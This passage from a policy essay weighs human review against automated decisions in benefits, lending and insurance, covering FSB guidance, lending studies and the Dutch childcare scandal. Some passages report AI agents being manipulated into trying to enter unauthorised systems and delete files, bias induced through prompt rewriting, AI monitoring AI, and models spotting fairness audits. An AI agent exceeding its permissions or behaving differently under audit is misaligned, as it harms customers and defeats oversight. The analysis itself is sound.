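The model prevents 2,000 wrong refusals overall but more than doubles them among families with irregular earnings. Huq answers such objections by arguing that going back to people doesn't solve the problem, because people make more errors and those errors can fall just as unevenly. That may often be true, but it isn't in this example, and an agency can't tell from an average which situation it is in. Splitting the work between the model and people works best here, but the agency must know in advance which group the model serves badly and be able to sort families into that group lawfully, which is easier with irregular earnings than with race.

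Huq adds that the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups. The fraud model described earlier would flag 5% of honest families in either of two districts, but 86% of its flags would be wrong in a district where 1% of families commit fraud, and 36% in one where 10% do. An agency that made the share of wrong flags equal, while catching the same share of fraud, would have to flag honest families at different rates. The same limit applies to human inspectors, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

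The operator may also choose a goal that harms the affected person. Suppose an insurer trains a model to find the claims that patients are least likely to appeal, and then refuses those claims. The model could be accurate, fast and consistent, and could treat men and women alike, yet a patient would be better off with a careless clerk who sometimes made mistakes in the patient's favour. Lobel's comparison begins with performance measured against "the desired outcomes", but the insurer and the patient want different outcomes.

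Kleinberg and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that training an algorithm requires an explicit objective, so the insurer's choice leaves a record that an investigator can read. A manager can hint to claims staff without leaving one. They say safeguards should target the people who build algorithms, because algorithms have no ulterior motives. But the investigator must first get access to the record, and can stop the practice only if some rule forbids that objective.

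## The case for limits that rise with risk

A rule strict enough for demands to repay a childcare benefit would end most small lending if it also applied to loans. Many financial supervisors would therefore set separate limits for each kind of decision. They would base what a person must do before a decision takes effect on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how independently the system acts.

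The amount of money is a poor guide to risk on its own. A fund that buys $1 million of government bonds by mistake can usually sell them the same afternoon at little loss, while a pensioner whose payment software sends $500 to a fraudster may never get it back. Limits based on risk can also apply in all four domains. A benefits office might let software renew an unchanged claim, and a health insurer might let it approve routine treatment, while both leave cuts and refusals to a person.

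### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) set out this approach in a draft of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which proposed 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The draft cites supervisors in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada as examples of authorities that stress strong governance, especially for important or risky uses of AI. The practices are not binding, and the FSB accepts that small firms and low-risk uses may need only some of them. The law firm Skadden predicts in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that they will influence supervisors anyway.

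Under the draft, a firm rates each use of AI on two scales. Materiality is how much the use matters to the firm's survival, its critical operations and its ability to meet legal duties, including those towards customers. Risk is the harm the use could do to the firm or its customers. The FSB separates them because an AI agent with a minor job may still have access to sensitive data or important systems, and could do great damage if it went beyond its instructions. Firms repeat both ratings from time to time, for example after an incident or before giving the system more important work.

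The ratings help the firm choose a form of oversight. The FSB describes six.

| FSB's term | What people do | FSB's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approval of a health insurance claim |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot that passes frustrated customers to staff |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps them watch the system | Automated alerts |
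| Human-in-command | Set the guardrails and the degree of autonomy | AI agents |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct results | Appeal against a refused loan |

Only the first of these is human review. The next four are versions of human monitoring, and an appeal comes only after the decision. In the FSB's examples, a person is involved before the decision for the patient and afterwards for the borrower. That difference seems fair because the borrower can more easily go elsewhere, although the FSB offers the examples only as illustrations. The Mills Review for the FCA also ranks systems by what is left for people to do, from using AI as a tool to observing it. The FSB's approach gives firms a basis for deciding where they should be on such a scale.

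The FSB says a reviewer needs the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests that firms study how reviewers respond, because one who accepts every recommendation unchanged may be "rubber-stamping", and one who constantly overrides an agent may have found that it is pursuing the wrong aims. For agents, the draft adds lists of prohibited actions, records of the steps between request and result, and approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value.

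The FSB would accept hard-to-explain models for some fraud detection because they predict better, while credit and insurance decisions may call for models that are easier to explain. Using a hard-to-explain model is reasonable if a bank only holds a card payment until the customer answers a text message. It is much less reasonable if a fraud flag by itself stops a family's childcare money.

### From the June draft to the October text

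In its reply to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) broadly agreed with the FSB about the benefits and risks of AI, and welcomed the recognition that not adopting AI can itself create risks. But it wanted the FSB to keep to general principles, and opposed turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules.

Other respondents asked how anyone would know whether a firm was following the principles. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations govern AI, wrote in its *Response to Consultation* that an independent assessor sees a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. Andrew Devin, an individual respondent, supported the practices but thought existing rules don't specify the evidence needed to verify and reconstruct a particular decision made with AI's help. That evidence is more useful to a borrower contesting a refused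 loan than the bank's policy on AI.

The FSB published the final text on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A trigger might be a payment to a new recipient or a proposal to cut a customer's credit limit. A firm can attach triggers to the few actions that could do serious harm and let the agent do the rest without approval.

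The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion to adapt personnel controls to agents in a way that "treats them as synthetic employees". It warns instead in the final text that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A bank that has watched a junior loan officer handle small loans well for a year has good reason to raise her limit, because she will probably bring the same judgment to larger ones. An agent's record is weaker evidence of how it will behave. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm that gives an agent access to a payment account should therefore test it again, however well it behaved before.

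Tests can reveal problems before they appear in ordinary use. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer that found people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this before customers could be harmed, but we can't tell from one firm's test how often such attempts would succeed elsewhere.

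### When a review is worth its cost

The FSB leaves firms to decide where the triggers go. A simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *p* be the chance that the system's decision is wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches and corrects, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *r* the cost of one review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *c* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when

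*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Suppose that 1% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones and each review costs $8. Reviewing 10,000 decisions then costs $80,000 and catches 40 of about 100 mistakes, so the operator pays $2,000 for each mistake caught. Review is worth its cost when a mistake would do more than $2,000 of harm.

All of these figures are invented, and the threshold moves a lot when they change.

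| Case | *p* | *c* | *r* | Review pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1% | 40% | $8 | $2,000 |
| Reviewers catch more | 1% | 80% | $8 | $1,000 |
| Reviewers catch little | 1% | 10% | $8 | $8,000 |
| Flagged families in the earlier fraud example, an hour per file | 86% | 40% | $40 | $116 |

The right value for *p* is the error rate among the kind of decisions being reviewed. In the last row, that is the 86% rate for flagged families, not the fraud model's overall rate of about 5%. An operator that used 5% would conclude that few of the flags deserved a review, but at 86% almost any loss justifies an hour's work.

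The loss *L* is often different from the sum in dispute. Suppose a benefits office wrongly withholds $1,200 and pays it back a month later. If the family borrowed to get through the month, it may have lost $60 in interest and late fees, and a review that prevents such mistakes is worth about 24 cents. But suppose one family in ten also loses its flat, at a cost of $25,000 in moving, higher rent and missed work. The average loss is then $2,560, and a review is worth about $10, more than it costs. In both cases, the office's records would show the same $1,200 withheld and repaid in full.

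Decisions can pass this test and still be too dangerous to automate. If a mistake costs $200,000 and reviewers catch only 10% of mistakes, an $8 review prevents an average loss of $200 and is well worth the cost. But nine in ten mistakes still get through, leaving an average loss of $1,800 per decision. An operator can use the formula to decide whether to add a reviewer to a system it already runs, but whether to run the system at all depends on the remaining loss and on how people would do without the system.

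The formula also assumes that reviewers never make things worse, but a reviewer may overturn a correct decision. With the starting figures, review corrects 40 decisions in 10,000. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns one in every 250 of the 9,900 correct decisions, that introduces about 40 new errors. If those do as much harm as the errors corrected, the operator has paid $80,000 without reducing the total harm.

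### Letting the machine say yes

Where wrong refusals do more harm than wrong approvals, the formula supports letting software approve applications on its own but requiring a person to decide every refusal. This is also cheaper than having people review every application. If an office receives 100,000 applications and the software would approve 80,000, people need to judge only the other 20,000, which costs $160,000 instead of $800,000. The approved families also get their money the same day.

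A rule that lets a machine approve but not refuse makes sense only where approving one person doesn't affect anyone else's chances. When a ministry awards a bridge contract to one bidder, it refuses the others, and giving one child the last place in a subsidised nursery means refusing the rest. A machine under this rule could not make either decision.

The most serious objection is that easy approval invites fraud. Under this rule, nobody reviews an application that the software approves, so a fraudster only has to work out what it approves. He can submit fifty invented households with different incomes and see which ones get paid. A fixed model gives the same result for the same file, which protects honest applicants from an official's mood but also means that whatever works once will keep working until the office changes the model or notices the pattern.

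An office that relies on old figures may miss a rise in wrongful approvals. Suppose each approval is worth $3,000 and 0.5% of approvals go to people who don't qualify. If reviewers catch 40% of these, checking an approval saves $6 on average but costs $8, so the office sensibly checks none. If fraudsters then find a weakness and the share rises to 3%, a check would save $36 on average. But because the office has stopped checking, it may take a long time to find out.

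Random checks help with part of the problem. If people review 5% of approvals, the office will see the error rate rising and can respond. But the reviewers would catch any given fraudulent application only one time in fifty (5% × 40%), which is unlikely to deter someone who can send hundreds.

It would do more good to let fraud software pull suspicious applications out of the automatic queue and send them to a person, but not refuse them. If the queue for review is long, honest families whom the software flags would have to wait for months. To protect them, the office could pay any application that nobody has judged within, say, three weeks. Fraudsters could try to flood the queue to make the office miss that deadline, so it would need enough staff for a surge. Whether the one-sided rule is still cheaper than full review once those staff are paid for depends on how attractive the benefit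 is to organised fraud.

If the office later finds that it overpaid an honest family, demanding repayment is an adverse decision, so under the one-sided rule a person has to make it. Otherwise, the software could approve a claim in ten seconds and demand the money back three years later, after the family has spent it.

### Too weak or too slow

People who want to keep whole domains for human judgment will say that this approach fails where abuse is profitable, because the operator rates the risk. For example, an insurer might wrongly refuse a $5,000 treatment. With a 1% error rate and reviewers who catch 40% of errors, a review is worth $20 to patients, well above its $8 cost. But the insurer has to pay out $5,000 for each mistake the reviewer catches, so if it counts only its own losses, it is better off without the review.

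The FSB's definitions only partly deal with this. Its measure of risk includes harm to customers, but materiality is about what matters to the firm, and wrongly refusing a few hundred patients may not threaten an insurer's survival. Its practices are also voluntary and apply to financial firms, so they would not have covered the Dutch tax authority. The risk-based approach therefore needs someone other than the operator to count the affected person's loss and measure the error rate. GFMA's preference for general principles would leave much of that to the firms.

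A strong argument for a flat rule is that it is harder to erode. A firm can quietly lower a risk rating a step at a time, and outsiders can challenge the new rating only if they can see the data behind it. A ban on automated refusals is much easier to check, because an inspector only has to ask who refused the claim. A supervisor could combine the two approaches by banning automated refusals above a certain loss and letting firms use their own ratings below it.

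Defenders of automation complain, by contrast, that review is too slow where volume is high. A payment company that handles a million transactions a day and has people review 1% of them for fifteen minutes each needs more than 300 reviewers working eight-hour days. The FSB warns that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", perhaps before staff notice, according to *Khaleej Times'* report on the draft, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Review also makes the affected person wait. If waiting costs a family $30, a review costs $38 in total instead of $8, and the threshold rises from $2,000 to $9,500.

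The FSB's answer is to use AI to monitor AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes systems that alert people when an agent exceeds its limits, while firms and individuals remain accountable. It adds that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. AI monitoring would keep up with the volume, but if the monitor and the agent use the same language model, they may well miss the same mistakes.

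Sampling is another way to cope with volume, and it works best against the repeated errors that software is prone to. In the earlier example, a model misread irregular earnings and wrongly refused 2,000 of 100,000 families. Reviewing every application would cost $800,000. A random sample of 500 would cost $4,000 and contain about ten of the wrong refusals, of which reviewers would catch about four. Four shift workers whose payslips were misread in the same way may be enough to show where the fault lies. Sampling does little for a family that loses its flat before the agency finds the fault, so a person should still judge the case first when the possible loss is large or irreparable.

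## Whether machines or people make better decisions about money

A human reviewer is worth paying for only if people catch mistakes that the software makes, so it matters whether people or software make better decisions to begin with. Researchers have measured this best in lending, because lenders make thousands of similar decisions a week and researchers can check those decisions against whether borrowers repaid. Meehl and Grove compared formulas with experts mostly on predictions about health and behaviour, so studies of lending can show whether their result also holds for money.

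### Two million applications for car loans

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States launched a system that decides on loan applications without an underwriter, the employee who assesses the risk and sets the terms. The firm kept its underwriters and sent each application at random to the machine or to a person, with a 50% chance of either, so the two groups of applicants were alike on average. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about 2 million of these applications, which led to 140,000 loans.

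The machine's loans earned the lender 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans. Borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a fall of 6.8%. But the machine's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, so "better" here means better for the lender. On a $20,000 loan over six years, a rate of 18.44% instead of 18% costs the borrower about $360 more. Avoiding default helps borrowers, since a defaulter can lose the car, but we can't tell from the experiment whether borrowers as a group were better off.

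Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The firm restricted lending to high-risk borrowers when the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. It also bid against other lenders for each loan, so an underwriter who wanted to win had a reason to offer a low rate to a risky borrower just below that limit. In that range, the underwriters' rates were an extra 0.27 points below the machine's. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower.

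The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. Many people would expect underwriters to do best on difficult files, where they can notice details that a model ignores. "Complex" here means that default was hard to predict from the borrower's figures. Thousands of borrowers fit that description, so a complex loan is not the same as a situation that nobody has seen before.

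Many of the loans were still running when the study ended, so Jansen and colleagues used a model to predict their outcomes. The result doesn't depend on those predictions, because the machine's default rate was 1.7 points lower among the roughly 18,900 loans whose full history they could observe. A more serious limitation is that they studied only one lender, whose underwriters had a motive to bend the rules. Indarte (2021), who discussed the study at a conference, asked how far the result applies elsewhere.

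Not every comparison has favored machines. In an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), an economist argued that loan officers at another lender added value despite their biases, even alongside an automated model that used more than 700 data points about each borrower. That older result is about people working with a model. The car loan experiment tested people against a machine, and its random assignment makes it stronger evidence on which of the two decides better.

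### The loans nobody made

A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions they want to judge also determined which outcomes they can see.

Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 defaulted. Researchers then build a model that would also approve 600 people, including 450 whom the officers approved. Of those 450, 27 defaulted. The officers refused the other 150, so there is no record of whether they would have repaid. The model would have had fewer defaults than the officers only if fewer than 33 of those 150 would have defaulted.

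| Default rate among the 150 | Model's defaults among 600 | Officers' defaults among 600 | Better at avoiding default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 36 | 60 | Model |
| 22% | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| 30% | 72 | 60 | Officers |

The simplest assumption, that the 150 would default as rarely as the 450 whom both approved, gives the first row. But an officer may have refused an applicant because he said his employer was closing, which appears nowhere in the file. If so, the 150 are riskier than they look and the third row may be closer. If the officers refused people out of prejudice, the first row may be about right. We can't tell from the data which is true. The estimate that New York judges could have jailed far fewer people has the same problem, since nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

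In the car loan experiment, random assignment gave both sides the same mix of applicants, so neither had an easier pool. But only 7% of the applications became loans, and the machine could have lowered its default rate simply by refusing more doubtful borrowers, without judging them any better. Jansen and colleagues found that the gap in defaults grew to 2.1 points when they compared loans with similar credit scores, debts and other features. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their data also don't show how many reliable borrowers each side refused.

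A lender could find out whether it refuses too many people by accepting a small random sample of those it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of those loans, and the borrowers who defaulted would suffer too. There is some indirect evidence that lenders do refuse too many. Khoei, Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) found that automated underwriting extended credit to high-risk borrowers without making default more likely.

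### Who gets the loan, and at what price

A lender can predict defaults well and still treat people unequally. The clearest evidence that automation reduces unequal treatment comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which supported small US firms during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed the amount at 2.5 times a firm's monthly payroll. Lenders therefore had no credit risk to assess and only had to choose whom to serve when they had far more applications than they could process.

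Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated owners' race from their names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the loans from online lenders, whose processes were the most automated, 6.2% of those from the four largest banks and 3.3% of those from small banks. Different firms may apply to different lenders, so these shares don't show that small banks discriminated. Howell and colleagues therefore also looked at small banks that handed their loan processing to a software firm partway through the programme. The share of these banks' loans going to Black-owned firms, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate.

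A third test came close to a randomised experiment. The online marketplace Lendio sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and online lenders, and the applicants had no say in where theirs went. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan from the banks, but there was no gap at the online lenders.

Prejudice explains only part of this. Lenders earned a fee of 5% on small loans, so a $5,000 loan brought in $250 however much work it took, and automated lenders could afford to make more of them. Black-owned firms tended to need smaller loans and to be in areas with fewer bank branches. Once Howell and colleagues accounted for such differences between firms, the gap in the use of online lenders shrank from 40 percentage points to 12. The remaining gap was larger in places with more racial hostility, which suggests that some loan staff discriminated.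 One author works for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, and another is an unpaid contractor there. The study tests automated paperwork, so it doesn't show whether a model that predicts default treats people equally.

The evidence from mortgages is less favourable. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, charge for credit risk by a fixed schedule and then carry that risk themselves. If two borrowers fall in the same place on the schedule, the lender has no risk-based reason to charge one of them more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) used this to look for discrimination in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, and found that lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers 0.079 percentage points more on mortgages for buying a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing. They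 also found that online lenders discriminated less on price and not at all on approval.

People who favour automation often cite that working paper, but its finding on price was weaker in the version published in 2022. There, Bartlett and colleagues report that online lenders' price gaps were similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which mainly helps people with small deposits. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses newer data, links automated underwriting to smaller racial gaps in who gets a mortgage but slightly larger gaps in what they pay.

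It is also unclear how much discrimination there is for a machine to remove. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) found that differences in credit scores, debts and deposits accounted for only about half of the racial gap in refusals in 2018 and 2019. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used more detailed confidential data on each applicant and attributed most of the gap to risk. They could not explain 1 to 2 percentage points of it, and they attributed part of that remainder to risk factors missing from their data. They also found that automated systems that were not given an applicant's race approved minority applicants less often, because those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt.

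Better prediction may not close that gap. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared a traditional model of default on US mortgages with machine learning. Machine learning predicted default more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit. A more flexible model can distinguish between many borrowers who get similar scores from a simple one, so switching lowers some borrowers' estimated risk and raises others'. In a simulation of how lenders would respond, approvals rose slightly overall, but racial gaps in interest rates widened.

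*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) finds that credit scores predict default less reliably for minority and low-income borrowers, mostly because their credit files contain less information. Suppose one applicant has two accounts on file and another has twelve, and each once missed a payment while in hospital. The missed payment hurts the first applicant's score much more, and no model can recover information that isn't in the file. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the gap in approvals. A loan officer reading the two-account file has the same problem unless she asks for more information, such as two years of rent receipts.

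### A model with the wrong target

The best-known case of an accurate model causing harm involves healthcare software of the same kind as Optum's ImpactPro, which helps choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs instead of how ill they are.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the medical records of patients at a large teaching hospital and the scores the software gave them. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so even a perfect prediction of costs would have ranked Black patients too low, and more data would only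 have reinforced that ranking.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the manufacturer to change the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Critics of automation cite this case because one mistaken choice by the designers affected patients across the country, and neither the company nor its customers noticed until outside researchers compared the scores with the patients' health. Supporters cite it because the researchers could measure the error precisely, trace it to its source and remove most of it by retraining the software, which was far faster than retraining thousands of doctors would have been.

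Both readings are fair, but the repair depended on conditions that are often missing. The researchers had access to the scores, an independent measure of illness to check them against, and a manufacturer willing to help. A rejected loan applicant has none of these, and she can't see whether the model was built to predict default, profit or the highest interest rate she will accept.

### Language models as underwriters

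The systems in these studies work on tables of figures. A lender could instead give an application to a large language model and ask whether to approve it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, note that such models usually do worse than established credit models on numerical data, and are attractive mainly because they can also extract information from text.

Researchers test language models for racial bias by sending them applications that are identical except for the applicant's race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that time, whether to approve each of the 6,000 versions and at what interest rate. It was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend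 approval for Black applicants than for identical white ones, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns in eight models from three companies, and when a name or city hinted at the applicant's race.

Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates to 0.14 points. This is encouraging for lenders that include the instruction, but it is a little alarming that a few words in a prompt can determine whether thousands of people get a mortgage.

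Tests of newer models have found much less bias. Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England staff writing in a personal capacity, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 approved both groups equally often. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) covers 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically reliable difference.

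These results don't settle the matter for lending. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 credit files, each under many names, and could not rule out a small penalty when a model ranked loan applicants side by side. Neither 2026 study asked a model to set an interest rate, and Bowen and colleagues found that a gap in rates persisted even after the instruction.

The tests can also mislead. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical files under names of different races, the models ranked all four equally every time and almost always identified the exercise as a fairness test. An auditor who uses only that method will learn little about how a model treats ordinary applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that a model favoured the first candidate in the list by about as much as the largest racial gap they measured. A lender that ranks applicants in batches and knows about this problem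 can shuffle the order and run each batch several times.

Equal decisions may not last, either. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the difference between a Black-associated and a white-associated name grew from one layer of a language model's calculations to the next, even though the decisions came out the same. When they amplified that difference partway through the calculation, they could reverse almost all the decisions in one direction. A lender would hardly do this by accident. But they also produced bias against Black applicants by retraining a tiny part of the model, and by letting a second language model rewrite the prompt without telling it outright to discriminate. So the FSB's warning about agents that receive new prompts also applies to a language model that only assesses applications.

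Changing only the name or stated race in a file also misses other details that can stand in for race, much as a gap in earnings can stand in for sex. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives the example of American postcodes, which are correlated with race because of segregation. It instead compares people from different groups who have similar finances. Counterfactual fairness is the idea that a decision should be the same had the person belonged to another group. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review of 414 articles that found none applying this idea to real credit data.

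None of this shows whether a language model judges risk better than a loan officer. Bowen and colleagues found that when GPT-4 Turbo was not told the applicant's race, its suggested rates were close to those of real lenders and helped predict which borrowers would fall behind. But they could check this only on mortgages that lenders had approved, so the selective labels problem also applies here.

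### Decisions without a repayment record

In the best experiment on ordinary loans, machines made more profitable decisions than people did, with fewer defaults. The evidence on unequal treatment is mixed, but automation reduced it most where staff had discretion over whom to serve. A law that required a loan officer to decide every car loan would probably raise defaults. It might also lower some borrowers' interest rates, which for some people would be a reasonable trade-off.

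That conclusion doesn't extend to rare events. Models learn from past cases, and Bossone warns that they can't reliably predict new kinds of shock. In April 2020, restaurants with no income looked like failing businesses in the data, though many would recover once the lockdown ended. A loan officer would have understood why they were empty, but she had never seen a lockdown either. Nobody has run a randomised comparison of people and machines in such a crisis.

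The studies also take their goal as given. Profit was a natural measure for a car lender, and by that measure a higher interest rate counts as a success. A public bank set up to help people other lenders refuse might care more about how many of them get a car without ending up with debts they can't pay. Researchers could train and test a model for that goal, but they can't determine from repayment data what the goal should be.

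Welfare decisions are even harder to judge, because a wrong refusal produces no clear signal like a loan default. If an office wrongly refuses a family childcare benefit, its records contain only the refusal. Someone would have to reopen the file to find the error, and that person might read the rules differently. Fraud figures have a similar weakness, since investigators find fraud only among the families they investigate. If they mostly investigate one district, using a model trained on their results will lead them back there.

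The PPP is the most like welfare of the programs in these studies. It gave out public money by a fixed formula, and by January 2022 the government had forgiven 81% of the loans, which turned them into grants. Automation got PPP money to firms that banks had been passing over. But Howell and colleagues studied software that helped lenders approve loans, and they did not examine what happens when an agency uses software to cut people off or demand its money back.

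## What caused the childcare and welfare debt scandals

Several agencies have used software to cut off people's benefits or demand money back, and some of the results became national scandals. The best-known cases come from the Netherlands, Australia and the US states of Michigan and Arkansas. Some of the policies these programs carried out would have hurt people whoever applied them, though critics of automation cite the cases as proof of the harm it does. To separate the effects of the software from those of the policy, we can compare what the software computed in each case, who checked the result, what the law required and how long it took to put things right.

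### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for registered childcare, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for those with low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so a parent may have to return some money even when nobody has done anything wrong.

In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the benefit, began using a program called the risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how it worked. Developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect applications from the past, and gave it several dozen risk factors. Each factor that a new application met added points to its risk score. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Scoring people on whether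 they are Dutch means scoring them on nationality, though the government denied that this made nationality a risk factor.

Officials accused families of fraud after reading their files, without knowing why the model had selected them. But the authority stopped a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family, so the suspension was an automated decision. This matches the version of the earlier fraud model example in which the flag alone stops the money and thousands of honest families lose their benefit.

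NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports a study by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights of all applications in 2014 and 2018, which found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be checked as parents of Dutch descent. Officials did some of this targeting without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, a parliamentary report found that civil servants manipulated the model from 2016 so that parents who were poor, single or foreign got higher scores.

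If a check found that a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or that the parents had paid their own share late or not in full, the authority treated this as enough to reclaim the whole benefit. Suppose two families each use €12,500 of childcare in a year and each pays €100 too little of its own share. The poorer family receives €12,000 in benefit and the richer one about €4,200. Both would have to repay all of it, so the poorer family would owe more for the same lapse. A proportionate rule would cost either family at most €100.

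If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the authority then automatically assumed that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. It refused to let her repay in instalments. Both families in the example would owe more than €3,000.

The courts could have softened the rule, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that a parent could lose the whole benefit over a lapse. Four government advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, alongside harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and the authority's refusal to explain its decisions to parents.

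In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection agency fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for processing applicants' dual nationality in a discriminatory way, according to a news article included in testimony to the Maryland General Assembly. The agency announced a second penalty in April 2022.

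### Repairing the damage by hand

The government is still trying to compensate the parents case by case. About 69,000 people applied, according to Rijksoverheid's government notice *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). By the end of 2025, the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, and the whole operation has cost about €6.9 billion so far, according to the government's answers to the lower house of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). A recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

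People decided which parents counted as victims, and their decisions were often wrong or late. The recovery agency gave each applicant a quick first check. 14,805 parents failed it but were recognised as victims after the full assessment, about a third of all recognised victims. Judges ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the date 14,083 times.

Parents can claim further damages if they lost more than the standard payment covers, such as a house or a job. Some 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and the state had settled with 3,300. About 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose one of two faster routes. A foundation running one of those routes was handling about 300 claims a month in September 2026. It needs to handle at least 675 a month to meet the government's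 end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

A recent court case shows why money alone may not repair the harm. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a mother from whom the tax authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, part of it correctly. Until 2022, the authority took so much of her wages that she kept €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she lost her home twice. She says all of the €197,092 she eventually received went on debts. A court in The Hague later held the state liable to her three children too, because the state had given too little weight to their interests. The court called the family's case exceptional, so other children will have to prove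 their own claims.

### How Robodebt invented debts

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme to recover benefits overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The public came to call it Robodebt. Its software compared the income that recipients had reported every fortnight with the tax office's record of their income for each year, which required no model or risk score. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the software issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

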